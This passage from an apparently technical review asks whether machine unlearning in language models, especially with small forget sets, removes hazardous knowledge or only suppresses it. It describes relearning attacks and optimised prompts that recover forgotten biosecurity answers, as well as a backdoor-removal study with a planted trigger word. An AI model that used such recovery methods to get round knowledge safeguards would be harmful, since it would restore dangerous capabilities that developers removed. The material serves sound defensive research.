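Here m is the part of the gradient common to all the documents, and dᵢ is the part particular to document i. Averaging over n documents leaves m unchanged, while the individual parts mostly cancel out. If m has length 1 and the dᵢ each have length 3 and point in unrelated directions, the average of the dᵢ has a length of about 0.55 for 30 documents and 0.12 for 600. The cosine between the average gradient and m is then 0.88 for 30 documents and 0.99 for 600. The small sample therefore pushes the model in nearly the same direction as the full set, even though each document's gradient is mostly individual.

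Unlearning can affect a question that none of the documents covers mainly through the common part, m. The success of small samples therefore suggests that m causes most of the effect, which supports the inference that unlearning from a few documents works through something general. It doesn't show whether m removes the facts or only suppresses them.

Pal and colleagues, who also suspect redundancy, think the effect might weaken for forget examples that are "independently and identically distributed". But independence is the wrong condition, because it means only that drawing one example doesn't affect which one comes next. If 600 papers are drawn independently from the literature on viruses, nearly all of them will still discuss infection, proteins and cells, so m is large. If 600 entries are drawn independently from a telephone directory, the numbers will have almost nothing in common, so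 m is close to zero.

Independence helps small samples represent large ones, which is why opinion polls work. Unlearning from a few examples would be less effective if learning or forgetting one example in the forget set didn't affect the others. Invented facts about authors come close to this, and forgetting hardly spread between them in experiments by Kim and colleagues.

### Broad changes and shared machinery

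Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, examined what forget texts have in common. They ran WMDP's biosecurity material through Llama-3.1-8B and ranked the directions in its activations by how much of the variation each accounted for. The top 50 also accounted for 36.4% of the variation in activations on ordinary biology text. In a smaller Llama model, the top directions corresponded to words like "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", and even "the". Directions far down the ranking responded to much more specific details.

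They then measured where training changes the smaller model, using 400 of these directions. If the change were spread evenly, the top 50 would account for 12.5% of it. They accounted for 25% to 41% under four standard unlearning methods, including NPO, and 17% to 27% under fine-tuning on the forgotten subject, which restores the knowledge. Unlearning and relearning therefore both act disproportionately on broad features of the subject. RMU wasn't among the four methods, but *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues mathematically that RMU, gradient ascent and NPO all act mainly through the few directions in which the forget data varies most. Those directions are easy to find from a small sample, which would also explain why 30 documents are enough.

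The retain set may make the change broader still. If it consists of Wikipedia articles, the model can keep both losses low by responding to almost any feature that distinguishes a biology paper from an encyclopaedia article. WMDP's own retain documents come from the same source as its forget documents, and *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* reports an average word overlap of 20.8% between the two biology collections. A model trained with those would need to make a finer distinction.

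A broad change may still damage the facts themselves, however, because different facts may depend on the same parts of the model. Sondej and colleagues compared the gradient for making a small Llama model forget that the capital of France is Paris with the gradients for other facts. The overlap was 84% for facts about other capitals, but only 7% to 10% for facts such as water containing hydrogen. It was about 50% for the same fact about Paris in German or Spanish, and weak in Russian and Portuguese. Trying to erase a fact about one capital would therefore affect facts about other capitals outside the forget set, even if the model didn't learn to react to geography as a subject.

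Losing machinery that many facts share counts as removal only if the parts that distinguish one fact from another are lost too. Suppose a model's score for each biology fact is s × wᵢ, where s comes from machinery that all the facts share and wᵢ is specific to one fact. Unlearning with a few documents can push s to zero, and the model then fails on every fact, but the separate wᵢ remain. Training on a handful of the facts raises s again, which brings back the others too. The model did lose some machinery, but by the recovery-cost standard the facts were only suppressed.

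Knowledge could also be destroyed with very little data, because destroying a fact doesn't require knowing what it says. If a developer reset half of a model's layers to random values, thousands of facts would disappear without a single forget example. Examples are only necessary to target the damage, so that the model loses biology and keeps everything else. If the weights that store biology facts were close together, 30 documents might be enough to find them. Researchers have found that the same neuron can serve quite unrelated subjects, which makes this unlikely. But the number of documents can't rule it out, so the last step of the argument doesn't follow from the others.

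### Recovery from few examples is better evidence

The number of examples needed to bring the knowledge back is more informative. Sondej and colleagues gave unlearned models five biosecurity questions with their answers, then asked them other questions on the same subject. The table shows the Llama-3.1-8B scores for correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Without examples | With five examples |
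|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.495 | 0.517 |
| NPO | 0.139 | 0.511 |
| RMU | 0.205 | 0.294 |

Five questions, like 30 documents, can't contain the answers to the others, and they hardly helped the original model. Yet they brought the NPO model almost to the original's level. A model whose separate facts had been destroyed couldn't recover like this, so here NPO had taught the model something general that left the facts in place, as in the argument from small forget sets. The RMU model recovered much less, so this test doesn't show whether RMU removed the facts. In Deeb and Roger's retraining tests, however, RMU also left most of the knowledge in place.

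Unlearning that needs few examples isn't always easy to reverse. RepSelect, the method that Sondej and colleagues propose, avoids the broad directions and is much more resistant to relearning. When used to stop a model from encouraging cruelty to animals, it reached more than half of its maximum effect with ten forget examples and all of it with 90. But this is a limited counterexample, because the researchers report the trend only for this one tendency. A few examples may describe a single tendency well, whereas biosecurity knowledge consists of many separate facts.

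### When the benchmark rewards disruption

The low scores may also be weak evidence about what the model knows, since a model that can't process the questions scores the same as one that has lost the knowledge. The separate test of general knowledge detects a model that fails at everything, but not one that breaks down only on biology questions.

Pal and colleagues give examples of such breakdowns. They prompted their RMU models with the start of a passage about urinary infections, which says that *E. coli* is the most common cause. The model trained on all the documents continued with punctuation marks, and the model trained on 5% of them produced fragments of Greek and French. A model that had only lost its knowledge of dangerous pathogens would presumably write a normal sentence about a common infection, even if it got some details wrong.

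This explanation fits suppression better than removal. If biology text triggers a disturbance in the model, as it seems to in RMU models, a small sample is enough to teach the trigger, and the facts can remain in the model. The disturbance might also destroy facts by accident, but we can't tell from the score whether it did.

### Attacks on small-set and full-set models

Pal and colleagues made three direct comparisons between models unlearned with small and full forget sets. In one, they attacked RMU models with prompts that an automated search had optimised to recover forgotten biosecurity answers. The last column compares the effectiveness lost to the attack with the effectiveness unlearning had added to the original model's 35.35.

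| Forget set | Effectiveness before the attack | After the attack | Points lost | Share of the gain undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 documents | 69.46 | 47.71 | 21.75 | 64% |
| 60 documents | 72.43 | 53.39 | 19.04 | 51% |
| 30 documents | 72.03 | 51.29 | 20.74 | 57% |

The small-set models resisted the attack no worse than the full-set model, and Pal and colleagues count this in favour of the small-set models' "faithfulness". But the attack undid more than half of the unlearning in every case. Matching the full-set model does not show that the small-set models lost the facts, because nobody has shown that the full-set model lost them. Only a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge could show whether the facts were lost.

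If training erased facts document by document, 600 documents should have erased many more of them than 30, and the attack should have recovered less. Instead, it recovered similar amounts from both models, as one would expect if both had learned the same general response.

The other attack could happen by accident. Pal and colleagues fine-tuned models unlearned with NPO on up to 600 examples of school mathematics problems or news articles, neither of which teaches biosecurity or hacking. Both the small-set and full-set models recovered forgotten answers. In some cases the small-set models recovered faster and further, most clearly when the researchers fine-tuned the biosecurity models on mathematics.

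They suggest that relearning can overpower unlearning when the fine-tuning set is larger than the forget set. However, every NPO model had the same number of unlearning steps, so the small-set models weren't trained less. Alternatively, when 30 documents are repeated many times, more of the change may fit the peculiarities of those documents and less may affect the subject as a whole. This would follow from the formula above, but nobody has tested it.

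The recovery matters more than the difference in speed, whichever explanation is right. Mathematics problems can't supply answers about biology, so at least some of the knowledge was still in the full-set models too. Fine-tuning on retained images alone also brought accuracy on forgotten images back to nearly 100% in image classifiers studied by Siddiqui and colleagues. They compared those classifiers with a retrained reference model, which Pal and colleagues didn't have for WMDP.

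### Why blending two models proves little

For the remaining comparison, Pal and colleagues blended the weights of a small-set model and the full-set model:

θ(α) = α × θ(small set) + (1 − α) × θ(full set)

Unlearning effectiveness stayed roughly constant as α went from 0 to 1, and was almost perfectly flat for the 5% and 10% samples. Researchers call two models linearly connected when they can be blended in this way without a drop in performance, and say they lie in the same basin, a continuous region of low loss. Pal and colleagues take this as strong evidence that unlearning with small samples is as good as with the full set.

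This is weaker evidence than it would be if the two models had been trained separately from random starting weights, because blends of such models usually perform badly. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that linear connections typically require models to share their early training, or require someone to rearrange one model's weights to match the other's. These two models began as the same copy of Zephyr-7B and differed only in a short final round of training.

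*Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) cites a 2020 finding by Neyshabur and colleagues that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model lie in the same basin. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) infers from this that the models are linearly connected, assuming the basin is roughly convex. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), fine-tuned models also stayed connected to the model they came from at small and medium learning rates, but not at large ones. Unlearning starts from a model that has all the knowledge, so staying close to that model is not evidence that the knowledge was removed.

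RMU models have another reason to show a flat line. The random numbers in RMU's target vector are all positive, so any two such vectors are fairly similar. In a space of several thousand dimensions, the cosine between them is about 0.75, and their average is about 94% as long as either. If activations blend roughly as the weights do, a model halfway between two RMU models would still shift activations on biology text about 94% as far, even if the two runs used different random vectors. The line could be flat because both models disturb activations in much the same way.

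Two unlearned models aren't guaranteed to be connected, so finding a connection provides a little information. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) examined language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model's position in the loss landscape helped predict how much it relied on a crude shortcut, counting the words the sentences share. Unlearned models could similarly have ended up in different places with different ways of forgetting, but the small-set and full-set models apparently didn't.

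But connected models with similar scores for forgetting can still differ in whether they show signs of having been trained on the material. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, looked for curved paths between models that had unlearned the same material. Along one path between two models that had unlearned MUSE's news articles with RMU, word-for-word memory, knowledge of the articles and utility barely changed. Privacy leakage, which measures signs that the articles were in the training data and should be zero, ranged from −100 to +100.

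A smooth path between two unlearned models doesn't mean that the unlearning was good, either, because a smooth path can also connect two models that both failed to forget. On TOFU, Cheng and Amiri measured the largest bump along paths between unlearned models. For a model with eight billion parameters, it fell from 7.5 to zero as the share of authors to forget rose from 1% to 10%, while unlearning got worse.

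Finding no connection between two models is more informative, because it suggests that they work differently. Cheng and Amiri found that most unlearned models on TOFU weren't smoothly connected to the retrained reference on measures of forgetting. NPO was the only exception, and NPO models fail other tests of removal. Pal and colleagues connected their small-set models only to full-set models, so their test provides evidence about whether the two kinds of unlearning are alike, but almost none about whether either produces a model like one that never learned the material.

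### How much weight should the evidence carry?

For domain-level targets, success with few examples is good evidence that unlearning makes a general change, but only modest evidence of suppression. The strength of the evidence for suppression depends on how often real removal would also succeed with few examples. To use invented numbers, suppose 30 documents are enough for 90% of methods that suppress a subject and 45% of methods that remove one. A success would then double the odds of suppression, from even to two to one. Nobody has enough examples of real removal to estimate the second percentage, but it can't be very low, because any method that removes a whole subject must affect facts that its examples leave out.

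The argument can be stronger for instance-level targets, because it is easier to know what the examples left out. Nobody could work out the exact wording of the rest of the Harry Potter text from a random 5% of it. Yet after NPO with 5% of the text, the model's verbatim memory score was zero. The training can't have targeted the missing passages one at a time, so it seems more likely to have stopped the model from reciting the books at all.

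The model's answers to questions about the books support this. It scored 3.48, while the retrained reference, which hadn't trained on the books, scored 28.90, so unlearning had removed answers that a model can give without that training. General damage explains only part of the gap, since the model had about half of the reference's utility but about an eighth of its score on the books. A recitation score of zero also doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone. When Cheng and Amiri moved gradually from an original model's weights to an unlearned model's, word-for-word memory fell first and knowledge of the content later.

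Private facts about a person are a different case, because forgetting one often doesn't make a model forget the others. If 40 examples make a model forget only the 40 facts they contain, the number of examples matches the number of facts forgotten, so the small number isn't evidence for either suppression or removal. If the same examples also stopped the model from stating hundreds of unrelated facts about that person, that would be a strong reason to suspect that it had only learned not to talk about the person.

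## Can unlearning from little data be made reliable?

A developer with a handful of examples gets one attempt, and usually has no retrained reference to check the result against. To rely on a method, the developer needs it to meet four demands, all of which researchers can measure:

- **Similar results across draws.** Different random forget sets from the same collection should give about the same result.
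- **Coverage.** The model should also fail on questions that the forget set doesn't answer. For an instance-level target, this includes other wordings of the same facts.
- **Little collateral damage.** The model should keep its general abilities and its knowledge of neighbouring subjects.
- **Resistance to recovery.** Retraining on some forgotten facts should bring back the others no more than it would in a model that never knew them.

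The same model has to meet all four criteria, because each is easy to meet alone. For example, a model that answers everything with gibberish is consistent and covers every question, and an unchanged model shows no collateral damage.

### Editing fifty facts at a time

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, adapt model editing, which changes a few weight matrices by a formula instead of by many steps of training. In each layer, the neurons add Wa to the running sum, where a lists their activations and the columns of W are their fixed vectors. For a fact about France, let a be the activations when the model reads "France", and let m = Wa be what the neurons add. ZeroUnlearn replaces W with DW, and chooses the matrix D with three aims:

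1. For every fact in the forget set, the new output has no component along any of the old outputs m.
2. The new output is close to a neutral one, such as the output that makes the model end its answer.
3. On 100,000 samples of ordinary text, the output stays close to what it was.

The method enforces the first aim exactly by removing the part of every layer output that lies along the directions of the old outputs. Suppose there is one fact and its old output is (3, 4, 0), which has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the layer now produces (5, 0, 2), the part along that direction is (1.8, 2.4, 0). Subtracting it leaves (3.2, −2.4, 2), which is at right angles to the old output.

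The deletion applies to every text, so it can also remove information unrelated to the forgotten facts. Lin and colleagues argue that this does little harm when the forget set is small. In the three-billion-parameter Llama model they used, 50 facts take up at most 50 of 3,072 dimensions, while 1,000 facts could take up a third. Their results only partly support this argument. The score on neighbouring facts was 20.6% after forgetting 10 facts, 14.9% after 50 and 12.2% after 1,000. Most of the drop had happened by 50 facts, when the method had deleted less than 2% of the dimensions, perhaps because neighbouring facts depend on those same dimensions.

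In the main test, the researchers drew 50 facts at random, made the model forget them, and repeated this ten times. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average scores in per cent before and after unlearning.

| Data set | Forgotten facts | Same facts, reworded | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (statements to complete) | 14.4 → 0.0 | 14.1 → 2.2 | 12.8 → 9.4 |
| ZsRE (questions) | 30.6 → 25.4 | 31.1 → 25.5 | 27.7 → 27.3 |
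| MQuAKE (questions) | 29.2 → 23.0 | – | – |

On CounterFact, almost all the right answers disappeared, and rewording the prompt brought back few of them. On the two sets of questions, the model's score fell by only about a fifth. AlphaEdit, an older editing method, did almost as well on CounterFact (0.6 on the forgotten facts and 2.6 on the rewordings) and kept nearly all the neighbouring knowledge (12.5).

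Each of the ten draws picked different facts to forget, so the spread shows how much the result depends on the target, but not how much it would vary if two developers had different examples of the same target. The draws therefore don't quite test the first demand. With 10 facts, the standard deviation on ZsRE was 13.6 points, though much of this must come from averaging over so few facts.

Lin and colleagues do not report trying to recover the facts. They show that the edited layers' outputs on forgotten facts form a separate cluster, far from the original outputs, and take this as confirmation that the information is gone. But RMU also moves activations far from their original positions, and it fails the held-out retraining test. Lin and colleagues' method edits only three layers, and other layers may supply the same answer, as one comparison in the paper suggests. When the researchers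 only deleted the old directions, without adding the neutral target, the Llama model still scored 30.0 on ZsRE, compared with 27.9 for the full method and about 34 for the unedited model on a larger sample.

### Ten examples of one bad habit

*RapidUn* uses small forget sets for a different purpose, to remove implanted behaviour. The researchers trained a Llama model on about 8,000 instructions. They had inserted a trigger, such as the word "aloha", into a tenth of these and replaced the answers with science-fiction nonsense. They assumed that a developer had found about 40 of the 799 poisoned examples and had 120 clean ones.

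The method gives each example its own weight, in four steps:

1. For every pair of examples, estimate from their gradients how much training on one affects the model's behaviour on the other.
2. Give each forget example a score, which is its average influence on the other forget examples minus its average influence on the retain examples. (The full formula has extra terms for the text of the poisoned answers.) Score the retain examples in the corresponding way.
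3. Turn the scores into positive weights that average one, and limit the extremes.
4. Run gradient ascent on the forget examples and ordinary training on the retain examples, multiplying each example's loss by its weight.

An example therefore gets a strong push if it represents the bad habit well and has little to do with normal answers, and a weak push if it would also disturb normal answers. The next table shows how often a trigger still produced nonsense, in per cent, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives the figure for triggers used in the poisoning, then the figure for new variants of them.

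| Forget examples | Gradient ascent, equal weights | RapidUn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39; 20 | 24; 15 |
| 20 | 31; 18 | 19; 12 |
| 40 | 25; 13 | 15; 10 |
| 80 | 19; 10 | 13; 8 |

The poisoned model produced nonsense 84% of the time for the known triggers and 46% for the new ones. A model retrained on the clean data did so about 5% and 4% of the time. With ten examples, RapidUn did about as well on the known triggers as weighting the examples equally did with 40. But most of the gain is possible without the pairwise estimates. In a separate comparison with 40 examples, the model still produced nonsense for the known triggers 16.8% of the time when the weights were based only on each example's loss, compared with 15.4% for the full method and 25.8% for random weights.

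This is better evidence on the first demand than the ZeroUnlearn results, because the stability test drew new forget and retain examples from the same pools for each run. With 40 examples, the standard deviation on known triggers was one percentage point, over only three runs. The new trigger variants test coverage. To measure collateral damage, the researchers tested how well the model followed checkable instructions, such as length limits. RapidUn lowered the score from 79% to 76%, and gradient ascent lowered it to 70%.

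The researchers didn't try to bring the habit back, and they state that their results don't establish deletion. The task also strongly favours small forget sets, because all the poisoned answers are the same sort of nonsense and ten of them represent the other 789 well. Ten facts about a person don't represent other facts about that person in the same way. In the paper's one test on knowledge, which used ten of TOFU's invented authors, RapidUn did slightly better than four other methods, but the forget set's 200 question-answer pairs contained everything the model was supposed to forget.

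### Preventing the model from growing suppressors

Neither method aims directly at resistance to recovery. *Erase or Hide?* starts from the neurons that hide an answer, which it calls spurious unlearning neurons, and tries to stop them from forming. It measures how much a neuron contributes to an answer as

contribution = activation × (change in the answer's probability per unit of activation)

A neuron with an activation of 2 contributes +0.2 if each extra unit of activation would raise the probability of the right answer by 0.1, and −0.2 if each extra unit would lower that probability by 0.1. Training can make an answer unlikely by shrinking the positive contributions, which the researchers count as erasing. It can also make the negative contributions larger, which hides the answer but leaves the positive contributions in place. For most of the methods the researchers examined, the negative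 contributions grew by more than the positive ones shrank.

Their method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient ascent with a retain loss:

penalty = λ × sum of (contribution now − contribution one step earlier)²

The sum covers only weights with a negative contribution. If these can't change much, training has to lower the positive contributions instead.

The researchers tested this on 33 questions about celebrities, each with three answer options. They stopped unlearning once the model did no better than guessing, and kept only the questions it now got wrong, so every method started at 0% correct. They then retrained the model on 10% or 30% of those facts and tested it on the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on that test.

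| Method | Llama, 10% | Llama, 30% | Qwen, 10% | Qwen, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68 | 73 | 53 | 67 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 48 | 55 | 28 | 43 |
| RMU | 53 | 76 | 42 | 47 |
| NPO | 18 | 19 | 23 | 48 |
| SSIUU | 15 | 14 | 5 | 29 |

A model that made a new random guess on each of these questions would get a third of them right. Gradient ascent and RMU score well above that on both models, so they left much of the knowledge in place. SSIUU stays below a third throughout, which is a good result. But at most 30 questions were left for testing, so the gap between SSIUU and NPO on Llama after 10% retraining is about one question.

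On TOFU, the target was 40 questions about two authors, and retraining used as few as four of those questions. After retraining, the overlap with the correct answers rose from 14% to 88% for RMU, from 19% to 45% for gradient ascent with a retain loss, and from 18% to 32% for SSIUU. Randomly mismatched answers overlap by about 20%. Some of SSIUU's rise may come from relearning how TOFU answers are worded, and measuring how much would require a model that had never learned about these authors.

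A look inside the models gives what I'd call for a different kind of support.

The researchers measured how often the model's middle and later layers ranked the right answer above a random wrong one. If the model didn't know the answer, this would happen half the time. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, it happened only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27, so the model must still have had some information that distinguished the right answer from the wrong one. After SSIUU, it happened about half the time.

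The penalty needs careful tuning. On the celebrity questions, a λ of 0.0001 left the model highly vulnerable to retraining, while 0.01 damaged knowledge it should have kept.

### Forgetting in the directions that relearning misses

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* explains recovery by where in the activations the change takes place. The directions in which activations on the forget text vary most, where unlearning does most of its work, are also the first that retraining on similar text restores. Under a simplified linear model of training, the share of the change that retraining reverses in a given direction is roughly

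1 − e^(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c × T is 0.03, retraining reverses 95% of the change in a direction with a variance of 100, but only 3% in a direction with a variance of 1. In the measurements, retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change in the dominant directions.

The proposed remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the top few directions before computing the forget loss. The loss then mostly rewards changes in the remaining minor directions. The researchers added MCU to RMU and to "MLP breaking", which pushes a layer's combined neuron output to be at right angles to its original output. They also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier method that filters common directions out of each weight update, and compared it with SAM, which makes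 a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

They used the held-out retraining test, retraining on 80% of the facts and testing on the other 20%. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy on the held-out questions, first after unlearning and then after retraining.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
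| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

MCU alone helped only a little in most cases, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement. The two together left biosecurity accuracy close to guessing even after retraining, and general knowledge (MMLU) fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. On cybersecurity, CIR with SAM did better than CIR with MCU. The held-out sets contain only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biosecurity questions, so gaps of a few points between the best methods mean little, but the gap between these methods and plain RMU is much too large to attribute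 to the small number of questions.

The combination also resisted an attack that trained the unlearned model to copy the original model's activations. The attack raised cybersecurity accuracy from 25.8% to 28.7%, compared with 25.2% to 58.6% after plain gradient ascent. This is a demanding test, although an attacker who had the original model would not need to recover the knowledge from the unlearned one.

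To check whether the size of the forget set matters, the researchers also repeated gradient ascent and retraining on cybersecurity with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the forget set. Each time, the dominant directions changed most and came back first, which shows that the weakness exists at all four sizes. The researchers used plain gradient ascent in these runs, so whether MCU fixes the weakness at the smaller sizes remains untested.

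MCU and CIR may not work as well when the forget set has very few examples of a whole subject. Forgetting spreads from 30 documents to a whole subject through the directions the documents have in common, and retraining restores those directions. MCU and CIR avoid them and work on what distinguishes one text from another. In these experiments the forget set had three sentences for every question, including the held-out ones, so forgetting didn't have to spread. If the sample left out most of the facts, such a method might remove only what the sample covers. When the target is a domain, there may therefore be a trade-off between coverage and resistance to recovery.

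### Copying the unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation avoids some of this conflict because it discards some or all of the old weights. In their Korean experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a student from random weights, and it had almost no head start in relearning the language. Distillation also works when the teacher is an unlearned model. The student learns the behaviour the teacher shows, but not the abilities the teacher has and doesn't use.

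Training a student from random weights is expensive, so their method, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

1. Unlearn with an ordinary method, which may only suppress the knowledge.
2. Mix random noise into the weights, which damages hidden and wanted knowledge alike.
3. Train the noisy copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, which restores what that model still expresses.

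More noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge but leave more damage to repair. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, where the target is real hazardous knowledge rather than a language or arithmetic.

The forget set matters only in the first step, so in principle a small one could be enough. But distillation can't make up for gaps in the forget set. If the model can still explain a dangerous technique after unlearning from 30 documents, the student can learn it too. A student that closely copies all the model's output probabilities could also inherit a suppressed answer's small lead over the alternatives.

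### Leaving the data out from the start

The alternative is never to train the model on the material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents filtering the pretraining data as a tamper-resistant safeguard for models with public weights. The model then has no knowledge of the subject to suppress, so an attacker has to train it on the subject instead of recovering suppressed knowledge.

Unlearning can start from a few examples because the model already connects them with the rest of the subject, but a filter has to judge every document in the training text. As an invented example, suppose there are a billion documents, of which a million deal with a hazardous subject. A filter that catches 95% of these lets 50,000 through. If it also wrongly removes 1% of the harmless documents, that is about ten million, or roughly ten for every hazardous one removed. A stricter filter would let fewer hazardous documents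 through but remove more harmless ones, which are likely to be those closest to the subject.

It also has to happen before training. A developer who learns of a problem afterwards must train the model again, which unlearning was meant to avoid. Finding all the text relevant to a single song or person may be impossible.

Nor does filtering stop someone who has good texts on the subject, as Glarou and Jaggi's experiment with medical papers suggested.

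### Well-known facts are harder to remove

Reliability also depends on which facts a developer wants to remove. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) sorted 11,600 questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. They trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on all the answers, then trained them to forget the most or the least popular 5%, 10% or 15%. They did not test 1% because they considered it too little data for a stable result.

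After gradient ascent on the most popular 10%, the eight-billion-parameter model scored only 41% on the facts it should have kept and 32% on other facts about the same subjects. After gradient ascent on the least popular 10%, it scored 87% and 84%. With Gemma 7B, by contrast, gradient ascent removed too little of the popular facts, lowering the score on them only from 0.91 to 0.85, while the score on the rare ones fell from 0.46 to 0.25. RMU lowered the score on the popular facts to 0.74, but also lowered the score on the retained facts from 0.50 to 0.32. Each result comes from a single random seed.

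The difference was small in the smaller Llama models and grew with size. Borisiuk and colleagues attribute the difficulty to popularity, since popular facts appear far more often in training text. The difference could also depend on when the models learned the facts. Before the researchers taught the models the answers, the largest one scored 0.536 on the popular facts and 0.051 on the rare ones, so it had learned many of the popular facts in its original training and most of the rare ones just before unlearning. The smallest model scored only 0.099 even on the popular facts, so both kinds were mostly new to it. Deeb and Roger also found that recently taught facts were easier to remove, which could explain both the gap and its growth with size.

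### Recovery tests with 1% to 5% of the data

The methods that best resist recovery were tested only on facts that their forget sets covered. This table shows what researchers tested, with RMU on WMDP for comparison.

| Method | Forget set | Different draws | Unseen questions | Collateral damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroUnlearn | 10 to 1,000 facts, the whole target | Ten, with different targets | Rewordings | Tested | Not tested |
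| RapidUn | 10 to 80 of 799 poisoned examples | Three | New trigger variants | Tested | Not tested |
| SSIUU | 33 or 40 questions, the whole target | Not tested | Same facts only | Tested | Tested |
| MCU with CIR | Sentences for 144 or 203 questions, the whole target | Not tested | Same facts only | Tested | Tested |
| RMU | 30 of 600 documents | Five | Most of the benchmark | Tested | Tested |

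SSIUU does not test the low-data setting, because its forget sets are 5% of the celebrity questions and 1% of TOFU, and the model should keep the facts in the rest. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, 5% means that the developer uses one document in 20 and wants the model to forget what the other 19 contain as well.

The recovery results for that kind of 5% come from Pal and colleagues' own attacks, which brought back forgotten answers after both RMU and NPO. The nearest result for private data is Chen and colleagues' test of unlearning with a chosen 10% of the Enron details. Fine-tuning partly undid that unlearning too.
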